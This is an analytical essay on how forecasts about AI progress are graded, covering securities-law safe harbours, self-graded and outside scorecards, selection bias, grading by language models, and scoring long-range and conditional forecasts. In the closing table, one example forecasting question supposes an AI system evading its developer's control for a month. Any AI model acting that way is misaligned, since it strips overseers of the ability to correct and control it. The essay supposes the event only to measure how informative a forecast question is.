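American securities law forbids false or misleading statements that matter to people buying or selling shares, but it gives companies much more leeway when they make forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements such as plans and projections. An investor who sues over a failed forecast will generally lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The safe harbour applies to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, can still bring a case.

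Courts also excuse "puffery", which is praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as a boast that a company has a bright future. Opinions get some protection too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Musk's "my guess" and Amodei's "I think" therefore offer some legal protection, whether or not either man chose the words for that reason.

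These rules discourage precise forecasts. A date, a percentage and a clear definition make a prediction easier to check, but also harder to dismiss as puffery. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer a vague phrase like "a few thousand days", which is how Altman once described the possible wait for superintelligence.

Tesla has for years tested how far a company can go in its claims about self-driving cars. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by shareholders who said that Tesla and Musk had misled them about the technology. She treated statements about the company's plans as forward-looking and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown that the remaining statements were knowingly false.

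Customers got further when, in August 2025, another federal judge in San Francisco allowed Californian buyers of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package to sue as a class. Their case relies heavily on Tesla's statement, from 2016 onwards, that its cars *already had* all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. A court can examine that claim without waiting for the future, because it is about cars already on sale. California's motor vehicle regulator also pursued Tesla over the names of its products. An administrative judge ruled against the company in late 2025, and in February 2026 the regulator dropped a threatened suspension of sales after Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

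The same distinction applies to the predictions about code. Amodei's statement of March 2025 was a forecast, so nobody could easily hold him liable for it. His statement in October that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic described the present, and the safe harbour does not cover such claims. He qualified it moments later, and an investor would still have to show that it was materially misleading, that he knew or recklessly ignored this, and that it caused a loss. Even so, a company takes a greater legal risk by overstating how accurate its old forecast was than by making a new one that is much too bold.

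A stock-market listing has partly offsetting effects on a company's legal liability for its forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they made their predictions in 2025, and the statutory safe harbour covers only companies that already file public reports. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from it. A company going public must therefore be careful with the forecasts in its prospectus, because buyers can sue over a material falsehood there without proving intent to deceive. Securities rules also restrict what executives may say to promote the shares before the sale.

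After the listing, the company gains the safe harbour but faces many more potential plaintiffs. Shareholders can sue as a class, and courts usually presume that they relied on what executives said in public, since the market price reflects it. The company must also describe its main risks in regular filings. Anyone can then compare an executive's claim on stage that AGI is two years away with a warning, in a filing the same executive approved, that it may take much longer or never arrive.

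## Who grades public predictions, and how the choices change the verdict

Securities law rarely punishes a failed forecast, so checking public predictions about AI falls mostly to the people who made them, to bloggers and to a handful of websites. Their records range from careful assessments to little more than lists of other people's embarrassing mistakes. Even honest graders can report success rates more than forty percentage points apart for the same predictions.

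### Partial credit and missing probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has one of the more complete records. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the report grades in the following edition. It keeps the original wording and publishes a reason for each verdict. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

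A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but failed one of its conditions. For example, the State of AI Report predicted a backlash against data centres in the United States. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the report graded the forecast as partial because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. The overall success rate depends a good deal on how much credit partials receive.

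| Treatment of partials | All 69 forecasts | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 57% | 45% |
| Leave them out | 59% | 40% |
| Count them as hits | 67% | 70% |

2025 was the writers' worst year by a wide margin on the strictest count, but it was as good as either of the two previous years on the most generous one.

The writers argue that nobody should compare their record with a coin flip, because most of their predictions are about unusual events. That is reasonable, but they don't say how unlikely they thought each event was. If they gave every prediction an even chance, their hit rate of 48 per cent means they were almost perfectly calibrated. If they were 90 per cent sure each time, their Brier score is 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent.

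Ajeya Cotra avoids this problem by stating probabilities. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she put at about 20 per cent. If those probabilities are right, her expected Brier score is 0.16, so readers know in advance what a good score would be.

Cotra still has to decide whether her predictions came true. One of the harder tasks she made predictions about was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the systems couldn't explain their results well enough to write such a paper. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she called the case ambiguous but thought AI had beaten the prediction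 "in spirit". A "yes" would give her a penalty of 0.64 on that question and a "no" only 0.04, so her ruling changes her average over ten questions by 0.06. To her credit, she leans towards the answer that worsens her score. Somebody else decided the outcomes of her 2025 forecasts, which she had entered in AI Digest's survey. In that survey she predicted revenue of about $17 billion for the leading AI companies, little more than half the actual figure.

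### Kurzweil's grades

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 of them. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong, and gave himself a success rate of 86 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers grade the same book. They divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a random order. The volunteers made 531 assessments. They found the statement true or weakly true in 42 per cent of them and false or weakly false in 46 per cent, and could not decide in the rest. A second group of volunteers worked under looser conditions, and only 30 per cent of their verdicts were favourable, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*.

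Some of the gap may come from how people count predictions. Kurzweil found 147 predictions where Armstrong and colleagues found 172, and in an earlier count he had found only 108. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* breaks down that earlier count as 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, which comes to 94 per cent. In one passage of the book, intelligent roads are used for long-distance travel while local roads remain conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Anyone who treated the passage as a single prediction would have marked it wrong. Splitting can also hurt the forecaster, because a false statement counts as four mistakes if three other statements depend on it.

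The bigger difference is probably in how graders interpret a prediction's wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct. His evidence included music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, Armstrong writes that Kurzweil interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Outside graders make mistakes too. A volunteer who hasn't heard of a new product may mark a true prediction false. Kurzweil also complained, with some justification, about a critic who listed three of his successes and five supposed failures but left out nearly all his other predictions.

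Missed dates explain less of the gap than one might expect. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and he counted this as "essentially correct" because IBM was due to switch one on in 2012. But even without the twelve predictions he put in that category, his score would still have been 78 per cent. The volunteers were also fairly lenient about dates, since their instructions allowed anything that had come true by 2011.

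Kurzweil has bet Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, he says, he will lose the bet, but his vision will have been essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries, if it ever happened. He is right that someone who misses by four years knew more than someone who misses by seventy. A grader can use the continuous ranked probability score to recognise this without calling a wrong date correct. For a single date, the score is the number of years it was off by, so with a first pass in 2033, "2029" would score 4 and "2100" would score 67.

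Self-graders can also borrow each other's categories. Andy Hines, the futurist who marked 66 per cent of his forecasts for 2025 as "on track", later compared his results with Kurzweil's in Hinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy*. There he relabelled the 66 per cent as "correct" and the 22 per cent that had needed a boost as "essentially correct", although the forecasts were not due for about another fifteen years.

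Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was an impressive result for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's. They were much less impressed by his marking of his own predictions, which they took as a sign that he doesn't make good use of feedback.

### Sceptics who keep score

AI skeptics can also grade their own predictions generously. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the AI critic Gary Marcus reports that sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 proved correct, "by my count". He sums up the year by calling GPT-5 "underwhelming" and saying that the economics of AI "look dubious", judgments that an investor in OpenAI might well dispute.

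The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a more thorough record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he has never changed the original text. He concludes that his predictions have held up "pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall.

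In many of his predictions, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction comes true if the event does not happen before then. Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent, so he was right, and he would also have been right if he had said 2020. He admits that the date was too optimistic, but the prediction still counts as accurate. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu attributes the economist Bryan Caplan's perfect record partly to the same kind of caution.

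One of Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He had created a category for such cases called "hemming and hawing".

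His objection has some substance, since companies in 2018 promised a car that needed no human help. But Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, relaxed the definition for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach fifty large cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote staff, and he still expects to be right. Under that definition, the San Francisco prediction looks badly wrong. In the same post he settled seven predictions before their dates had arrived, six in his favour. He conceded that the seventh, that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic. His reasons for each verdict are mostly convincing, but an outside judge would probably have waited.

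### Who reads the wording

Outside graders have less to gain from a lenient verdict, but they also have to decide what a prediction meant. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven claims on 4 September. Five had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. It is unclear from the site who runs it, so it is more useful as an example of how such ledgers work than as an authority.

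One of the misses is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The ledger's test is whether AI had reduced the demand for radiologists or their number by about 2021. It hadn't, and the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023. That shows Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't test his prediction that software would read scans better than people by 2021.

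The one hit, a bet by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, has a different weakness. A bet shows only that someone thought an event more likely than the odds implied. Yudkowsky could have considered gold unlikely and still have been right to take the bet, so nobody can tell how impressive the hit was without knowing the probability he assigned.

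Two graders of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* disagreed about its clearest failure. Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (March 2026), which relied on Claude for the analysis, picked the revenue forecast. Aschenbrenner had predicted revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure Harris had was $60 billion. A reader replied that this was not so bad with months still to go, and Harris softened the wording. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so whether the forecast missed depends on which companies' revenue is counted.

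In the two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, the grader marked as wrong Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source AI would fade, because the best freely available models were only three to six months behind the leaders. The grader acknowledged that Aschenbrenner was right on a narrower reading, in which the very best models stay proprietary, but preferred the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. The grader also wrote that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

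### Which claims get in

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 statements by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. It excludes predictions that came true on time, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. It also leaves out most people who expect progress too late, because a claim qualifies only once its deadline has passed, and theirs seldom have. Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic, but for this reason that doesn't show that AI forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. For example, the AI researchers whose median date for solving a famous mathematical problem was 2054 were wrong by decades, but a list like this could not include them until 2054.

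Keenable is open about some of its harder cases. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a forecast with probabilities, but Keenable grades only the early end of his range, which he had called plausible. Under that method, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave the date by which an event had a 10 per cent chance of happening would be marked wrong about nine times in ten.

Selection can distort the result even when a list includes both successes and failures. Suppose executives make a hundred predictions and fifty come true. A blogger who is four times as likely to notice a failure as a success might collect forty failures and ten successes, grade them all correctly, and still conclude that executives are right one time in five. An admirer with the opposite habit, grading just as accurately, would conclude that they are right four times in five.

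The choice of which predictions to grade can change the verdict. One list might include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code within six months, and Sam Altman's that agents might join the workforce in 2025. On the usual readings, all three were wrong. Another might include OpenAI's target of a research intern by September 2026, its forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and Eric Schmidt's prediction of AI mathematicians within a year. Arguably, all three were right, although OpenAI judged the first one itself. The first list supports the view that executives are usually wrong, while the second makes even Todd's verdict that they were only slightly too optimistic look harsh.

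Most scorecards resemble the first list. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), from the anonymous site Intelligibberish, picks five bold claims and finds that none clearly came true. Amodei's and Musk's predictions appear there as well as in AI Forecast Ledger and on Keenable's list, so agreement among the three may reflect the same few failures. AI Forecast Ledger also has only five settled claims. Even if these were a random selection, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 72 per cent.

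A list of predictions drawn up before the outcomes are known is better evidence than a list of failures gathered afterwards. Brooks has republished the same chart of executives' promises about self-driving cars for years, starting before some of the dates arrived. Eighteen of its twenty predictions have now come due, and he says none of those has come true. However, all twenty concern one technology, and the verdict depends on Brooks's strict definition of self-driving.

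### Grading by language model

Arb Research needed about eight weeks of one person's time to grade the predictions of three science-fiction writers, and few people are likely to do the same by hand for every pundit. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could find the predictions in a text and score them. He used a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov in which Arb had found fourteen predictions.

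OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, even with settings meant to keep its output stable. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In the run Spicer reports, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same score as Arb did. It missed a prediction that people would return to the Moon "in force", perhaps because it had merged several statements about space into one. Spicer also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be on a new text.

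People have since used newer models on a much larger scale. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) had Claude and ChatGPT extract and grade 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. They graded his testable claims right more often than wrong, and rated his specific technical criticisms the most accurate. A collection that large greatly reduces the temptation to cherry-pick. But Marcus repeats many of his points, so the collection contains far fewer separate tests of his judgement than claims.

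Asking a second model is a useful check, but it can catch only some mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger has DeepSeek V4 and Grok verify verdicts without seeing each other's answers, and they agreed that Hinton's prediction had failed. But both applied the ledger's own test, which was the doubtful part of the verdict. Grok is also an awkward choice because the ledger grades Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok. Models sometimes disagree. When Cotra asked two models whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party, one answered that it had probably happened but nobody had documented it, and the other answered that it hadn't happened. Lenz, a fact-checking platform, found that the verdict on a claim can depend on which model the user asks.

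In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several leading models about claims it was about to cover in its own articles. It found multiple errors and concluded that nobody should rely on the models as a foolproof check, especially for breaking news. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, tested chatbots on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged, and the chatbots cited PolitiFact more than any other source. A model grading Amodei's prediction could similarly find somebody else's scorecard and copy the verdict, along with any mistake in it.

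Automated grading would be easier to trust if its operators fixed the test for each prediction before looking for evidence, and gave the model dated sources instead of letting it search for opinions. They should also run the model several times, publish how much its grades vary, and compare them with human grades on texts that weren't used to write the instructions. They shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because Armstrong's two groups of volunteers were twelve points apart when grading Kurzweil's predictions.

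### Who gets a hearing

A published grade can help a reputation. Luu notes that people often repeat Kurzweil's 86 per cent, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him. When IEEE Spectrum examined Kurzweil's record, the university was charging $15,000 for a nine-day executive course, and the magazine observed that his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. Nobody has a similar reason to publicise the volunteers' 42 per cent.

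Brooks's scorecards have also brought him some attention. A week after the latest one appeared, Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, told Los Angeles Times readers that they should be thankful for him. But Brooks was famous long before he began scoring his predictions, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Daniel Kokotajlo is a clearer example of someone who gained an audience through his record. Many people went back to his 2021 scenario because so much of it had come true. Scored forecasts also earned superforecasters their title and brought Good Judgment much of its business.

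It is harder to find anyone who lost an audience because of a bad record. Musk has more entries on Keenable's list than anybody else, and journalists still report each new date he gives. Nobody seems to have tested this properly by comparing how often reporters quote a forecaster before and after a bad grade appears. A bad grade would probably have little effect for the heads of AI companies. They decide what to build and how much to spend, so people have good reason to listen to them even when their dates are usually wrong.

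## Forecasts that resolve too late or never

Graders can now check predictions for 2025, though they may be too strict or too lenient. They can't yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive or of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and they can never check forecasts of what a policy would have done if no government adopted it. People use such forecasts to argue for pausing AI development or speeding it up, so they matter more than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

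### Why some claims resist checking

Some forecasts can take decades to resolve. In 1997 Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, and the answer may not be known until 2097. By then, the data needed to check a forecast may also be gone. In his 2019 review of long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The forecast was clearly worded, but the analysts who checked it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

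Waiting doesn't help if people disagree about what would count as AGI. The organisers of the 2022 existential risk tournament dealt with this by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge can make almost any vague forecast precise, though often at a prohibitive cost. Forecasters must also then predict what the judge will say. A forecaster might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2030, and think Bostrom 80 per cent likely to affirm it if it does and 1 per cent likely if it doesn't. Her answer should be about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI twice as likely, but Bostrom half as likely to affirm it if it exists, should also answer about 9 per cent.

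Extinction would leave nobody to score forecasts of it, so scoring gives forecasters no incentive to be honest about the risk. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10 per cent and reports 10 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to receive a Brier penalty of 0.01. If she reports zero, she receives no penalty whether or not people survive, and a larger prize for accuracy would only strengthen her incentive to report zero.

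### What happened to 25-year forecasts

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on distant dates. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Some forecasters specialised in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. The last column gives the score for always forecasting the frequency with which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

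| Subject | Specialists | Others | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The nuclear specialists' warnings were more reliable than those of the other forecasters. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the others. Their 25-year forecasts scored about 0.05, better than the 0.12 they would have scored by predicting no change. Specialist knowledge made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders.

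*The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that the number of things that could upset a forecast grows so fast with time that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls. The nuclear results are evidence against this as a general rule. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. About two-thirds of all the answers were zero. The study shows that some 25-year forecasts can be good, but it gives little reason to expect this of forecasts about AI, which has not been a slow-moving subject.

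Even here, some outcomes were open to dispute. The researchers recorded no change in the China–India border, for example. Recording a change would worsen the average 25-year score on borders from 0.15 to 0.17, close to the constant forecast's score.

### Trusting whoever was right in the short run

Experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried about long-run threats, especially AI, than superforecasters were. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. An obvious way to settle the disagreement is to believe whoever forecast better on the questions that have already resolved.

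The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate, so their record gives no reason to prefer the higher or the lower risk estimates.

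Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so this result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over the long run. The test was also weak, because with 169 participants chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. If half the variation in the accuracy scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. The choice of questions matters too. The experts were more worried and did less badly on the AI questions, so a reader who looked only at those questions would lean towards the experts' view, but the experts made larger errors on climate technology.

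Tetlock's forecasts of nuclear war gave a similarly unhelpful result. In 1997 the proliferation specialists saw less risk over the next 10 and 25 years than the others did, and they scored better because no nuclear war occurred.

| Chance of nuclear weapons being used within | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

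Over 50 and 100 years the two groups gave almost the same figures, so knowing which had the better record does not change the forecast for 2097. That record may also be partly luck. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of 25 years without one would still have been 28 per cent. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have looked worse than everyone else.

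Track records are especially poor evidence of who can forecast rare disasters. Superforecasters made their reputations on questions whose writers thought the event had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of happening. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede that nobody has tested whether the same people can judge much smaller risks. They also set out their critics' argument that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated. That timescale is realistic. If one forecaster puts the annual risk of some catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, a hundred years without the catastrophe favour the second by only about 2.5 to 1, and 300 years by about 15 to 1.

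### Scoring the years that have passed

A forecast that spreads its probability over many years can receive a partial score long before the final year. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gives it 2 per cent. If 2026 ends without AGI, their Brier penalties are 0.20² = 0.04 and 0.02² = 0.0004.

The first forecaster gave an 80 per cent chance to what happened, and the second gave it 98 per cent. The first forecaster's penalty is a hundred times the second's, but the result is only slight evidence that the second is better. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by 98 to 80, or about 55 to 45.

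Until AGI arrives, partial scores can only favour whoever expected it later. If the same two people put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 35 and 4 per cent, and it arrives that year, their penalties for 2027 will be 0.42 and 0.92, and their ranking will reverse. Partial scoring also requires someone to rule that AGI has not arrived, and that ruling is open to dispute now that Elon Musk has declared that superintelligence is here.

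Partial scoring is nearly useless for extinction forecasts. A 10 per cent risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.14 per cent a year, and the penalty for each year of survival is about two millionths. A forecaster who says zero will score slightly better every year that humanity survives, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to record the error.

### Whether the revisions make sense

A forecaster's revisions can be informative even when nobody knows the answer. If she already expects to raise her forecast next month, she should raise it now, so a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of her next revision. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn this principle into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

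They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a single revision from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. So in the long run, her total movement should equal the total fall in her uncertainty.

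Suppose someone is waiting to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads. Her forecast starts at 25 per cent, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to zero and its movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, her forecast rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 100 per cent or zero, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

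A forecaster following the news about AI might produce a series like this one.

| Month | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | | 0.21 |
| April | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| July | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| October | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| December | 40% | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Her movement adds up to 0.21, yet she is slightly less certain in December than she was in January. That looks like overreaction to each new headline, but it could also be an unlucky run of conflicting evidence. Augenblick and Rabin suspect that movement in a series starting at 50 per cent has to exceed about 1.3 before one can call it irrational with 95 per cent confidence, and the threshold they can prove is higher. Reaching 1.3 takes 33 swings of 20 points each.

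The test works much better on many series of forecasts together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others, so the test seems to detect a habit of the forecaster.

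AI forecasters could be tested in the same way only if they regularly published their probability for a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2030, but many publish a changing date instead. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of revised expected values could be rational if we don't know how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster had in mind. Median dates raise much the same problem, so the test can't show whether Daniel Kokotajlo revised his medians rationally. Even with a fixed claim, a forecaster who says 5 per cent every month, whatever happens, will pass the test until the question resolves.

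Forecasts for different periods should also be consistent with each other. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year implies a 63 per cent risk over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters' 10- and 25-year figures followed from their 5-year ones, and found an average gap of 8 percentage points. They present such consistency as a mark of the better forecasters, but their own regression showed no significant difference between specialists and others on this measure.

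### Predicting another panel's answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that may never have an answer. The method splits skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, she can best predict their median by estimating the truth herself.

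Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure that they try to be accurate. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero without doing any work. Agreeing on zero stops working only if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the modelling regardless.

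To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions that would be resolved within weeks, on topics such as oil prices, Covid cases and the weather. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that nobody would score them. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third group's. On a measure that also included the ranges people gave, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy, but still better than the unscored group.

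This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that it works for forecasts about AGI or extinction, because everyone in the experiment could look up recent figures for what they were forecasting.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American Covid deaths each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 who answered admitted that they had sometimes misreported their beliefs, though usually only slightly.

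Reciprocal scoring is circular in that it rewards agreement, so it can't correct a mistake both teams share. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of olympiad gold by 2025. Someone who privately thought the chance was 30 per cent, and who knew what superforecasters believed, would have earned more by forecasting 2 per cent. An employee of an AI company who had seen an unreleased model would have the same reason to keep quiet about it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely, so that any useful fact probably reaches both teams, but a company secret might not reach either.

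The Forecasting Research Institute used a related idea in LEAP, its monthly expert panel, and then misread the answers. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each was closest to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts' average for that scenario was 23 per cent, which the first report presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

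A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that she will win. Similarly, one expert might answer 23 because he gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, while another might be certain of moderate progress but expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. Even the scenario closest to reality could differ considerably from it. Readers, including titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report.

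### Policies that nobody adopted

A government, like Iklé's car buyer, never learns how the option it rejected would have turned out. Forecasters often try to get around this by asking two conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if countries pause AI development and how likely it is if they don't. But the difference between the answers can be badly misleading.

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe either way. Governments are much more likely to order a pause if AI looks dangerous.

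| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 2% |

A forecaster who believes all this should put the risk at 9 per cent if there is a pause and about 5 per cent if there isn't, because a pause would be a sign that AI was dangerous. Anyone who took the difference to be the effect of the pause would wrongly conclude that pausing nearly doubles the risk.

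Karger and colleagues avoid the problem by telling forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect at once and that nothing else changes. Forecasters then answer the right question, but there is no outcome to score, so Karger and colleagues also use reciprocal scoring. Alexander describes another approach, which the Forecasting Research Institute is trying in the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they see both what happened and what would have happened. This can test whether an AI forecaster confuses cause with coincidence, but not whether it understands legislatures. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they struggled even with ordinary conditional questions.

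### Nearer questions about the distant future

Forecasters can also look for events in the next few years that should change people's views about the next century. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" and proposes measuring how informative forecasters find each candidate question.

One way to do this is with Augenblick and Rabin's definition of movement. For example, one could ask someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent what her estimate would be after learning the answer to each of two questions that resolve in 2030.

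| Question | Chance of "yes" | Her risk if "yes" | Her risk if "no" | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system evade its developer's control for a month? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Will AI pass a certain benchmark? | 50% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 0.000025 |

By this measure, the question about control is 400 times as informative to her, but the benchmark question is much easier to write and resolve. Forecasters in a tournament full of benchmark questions could therefore earn excellent accuracy records while telling its sponsors almost nothing about what they wanted to know.

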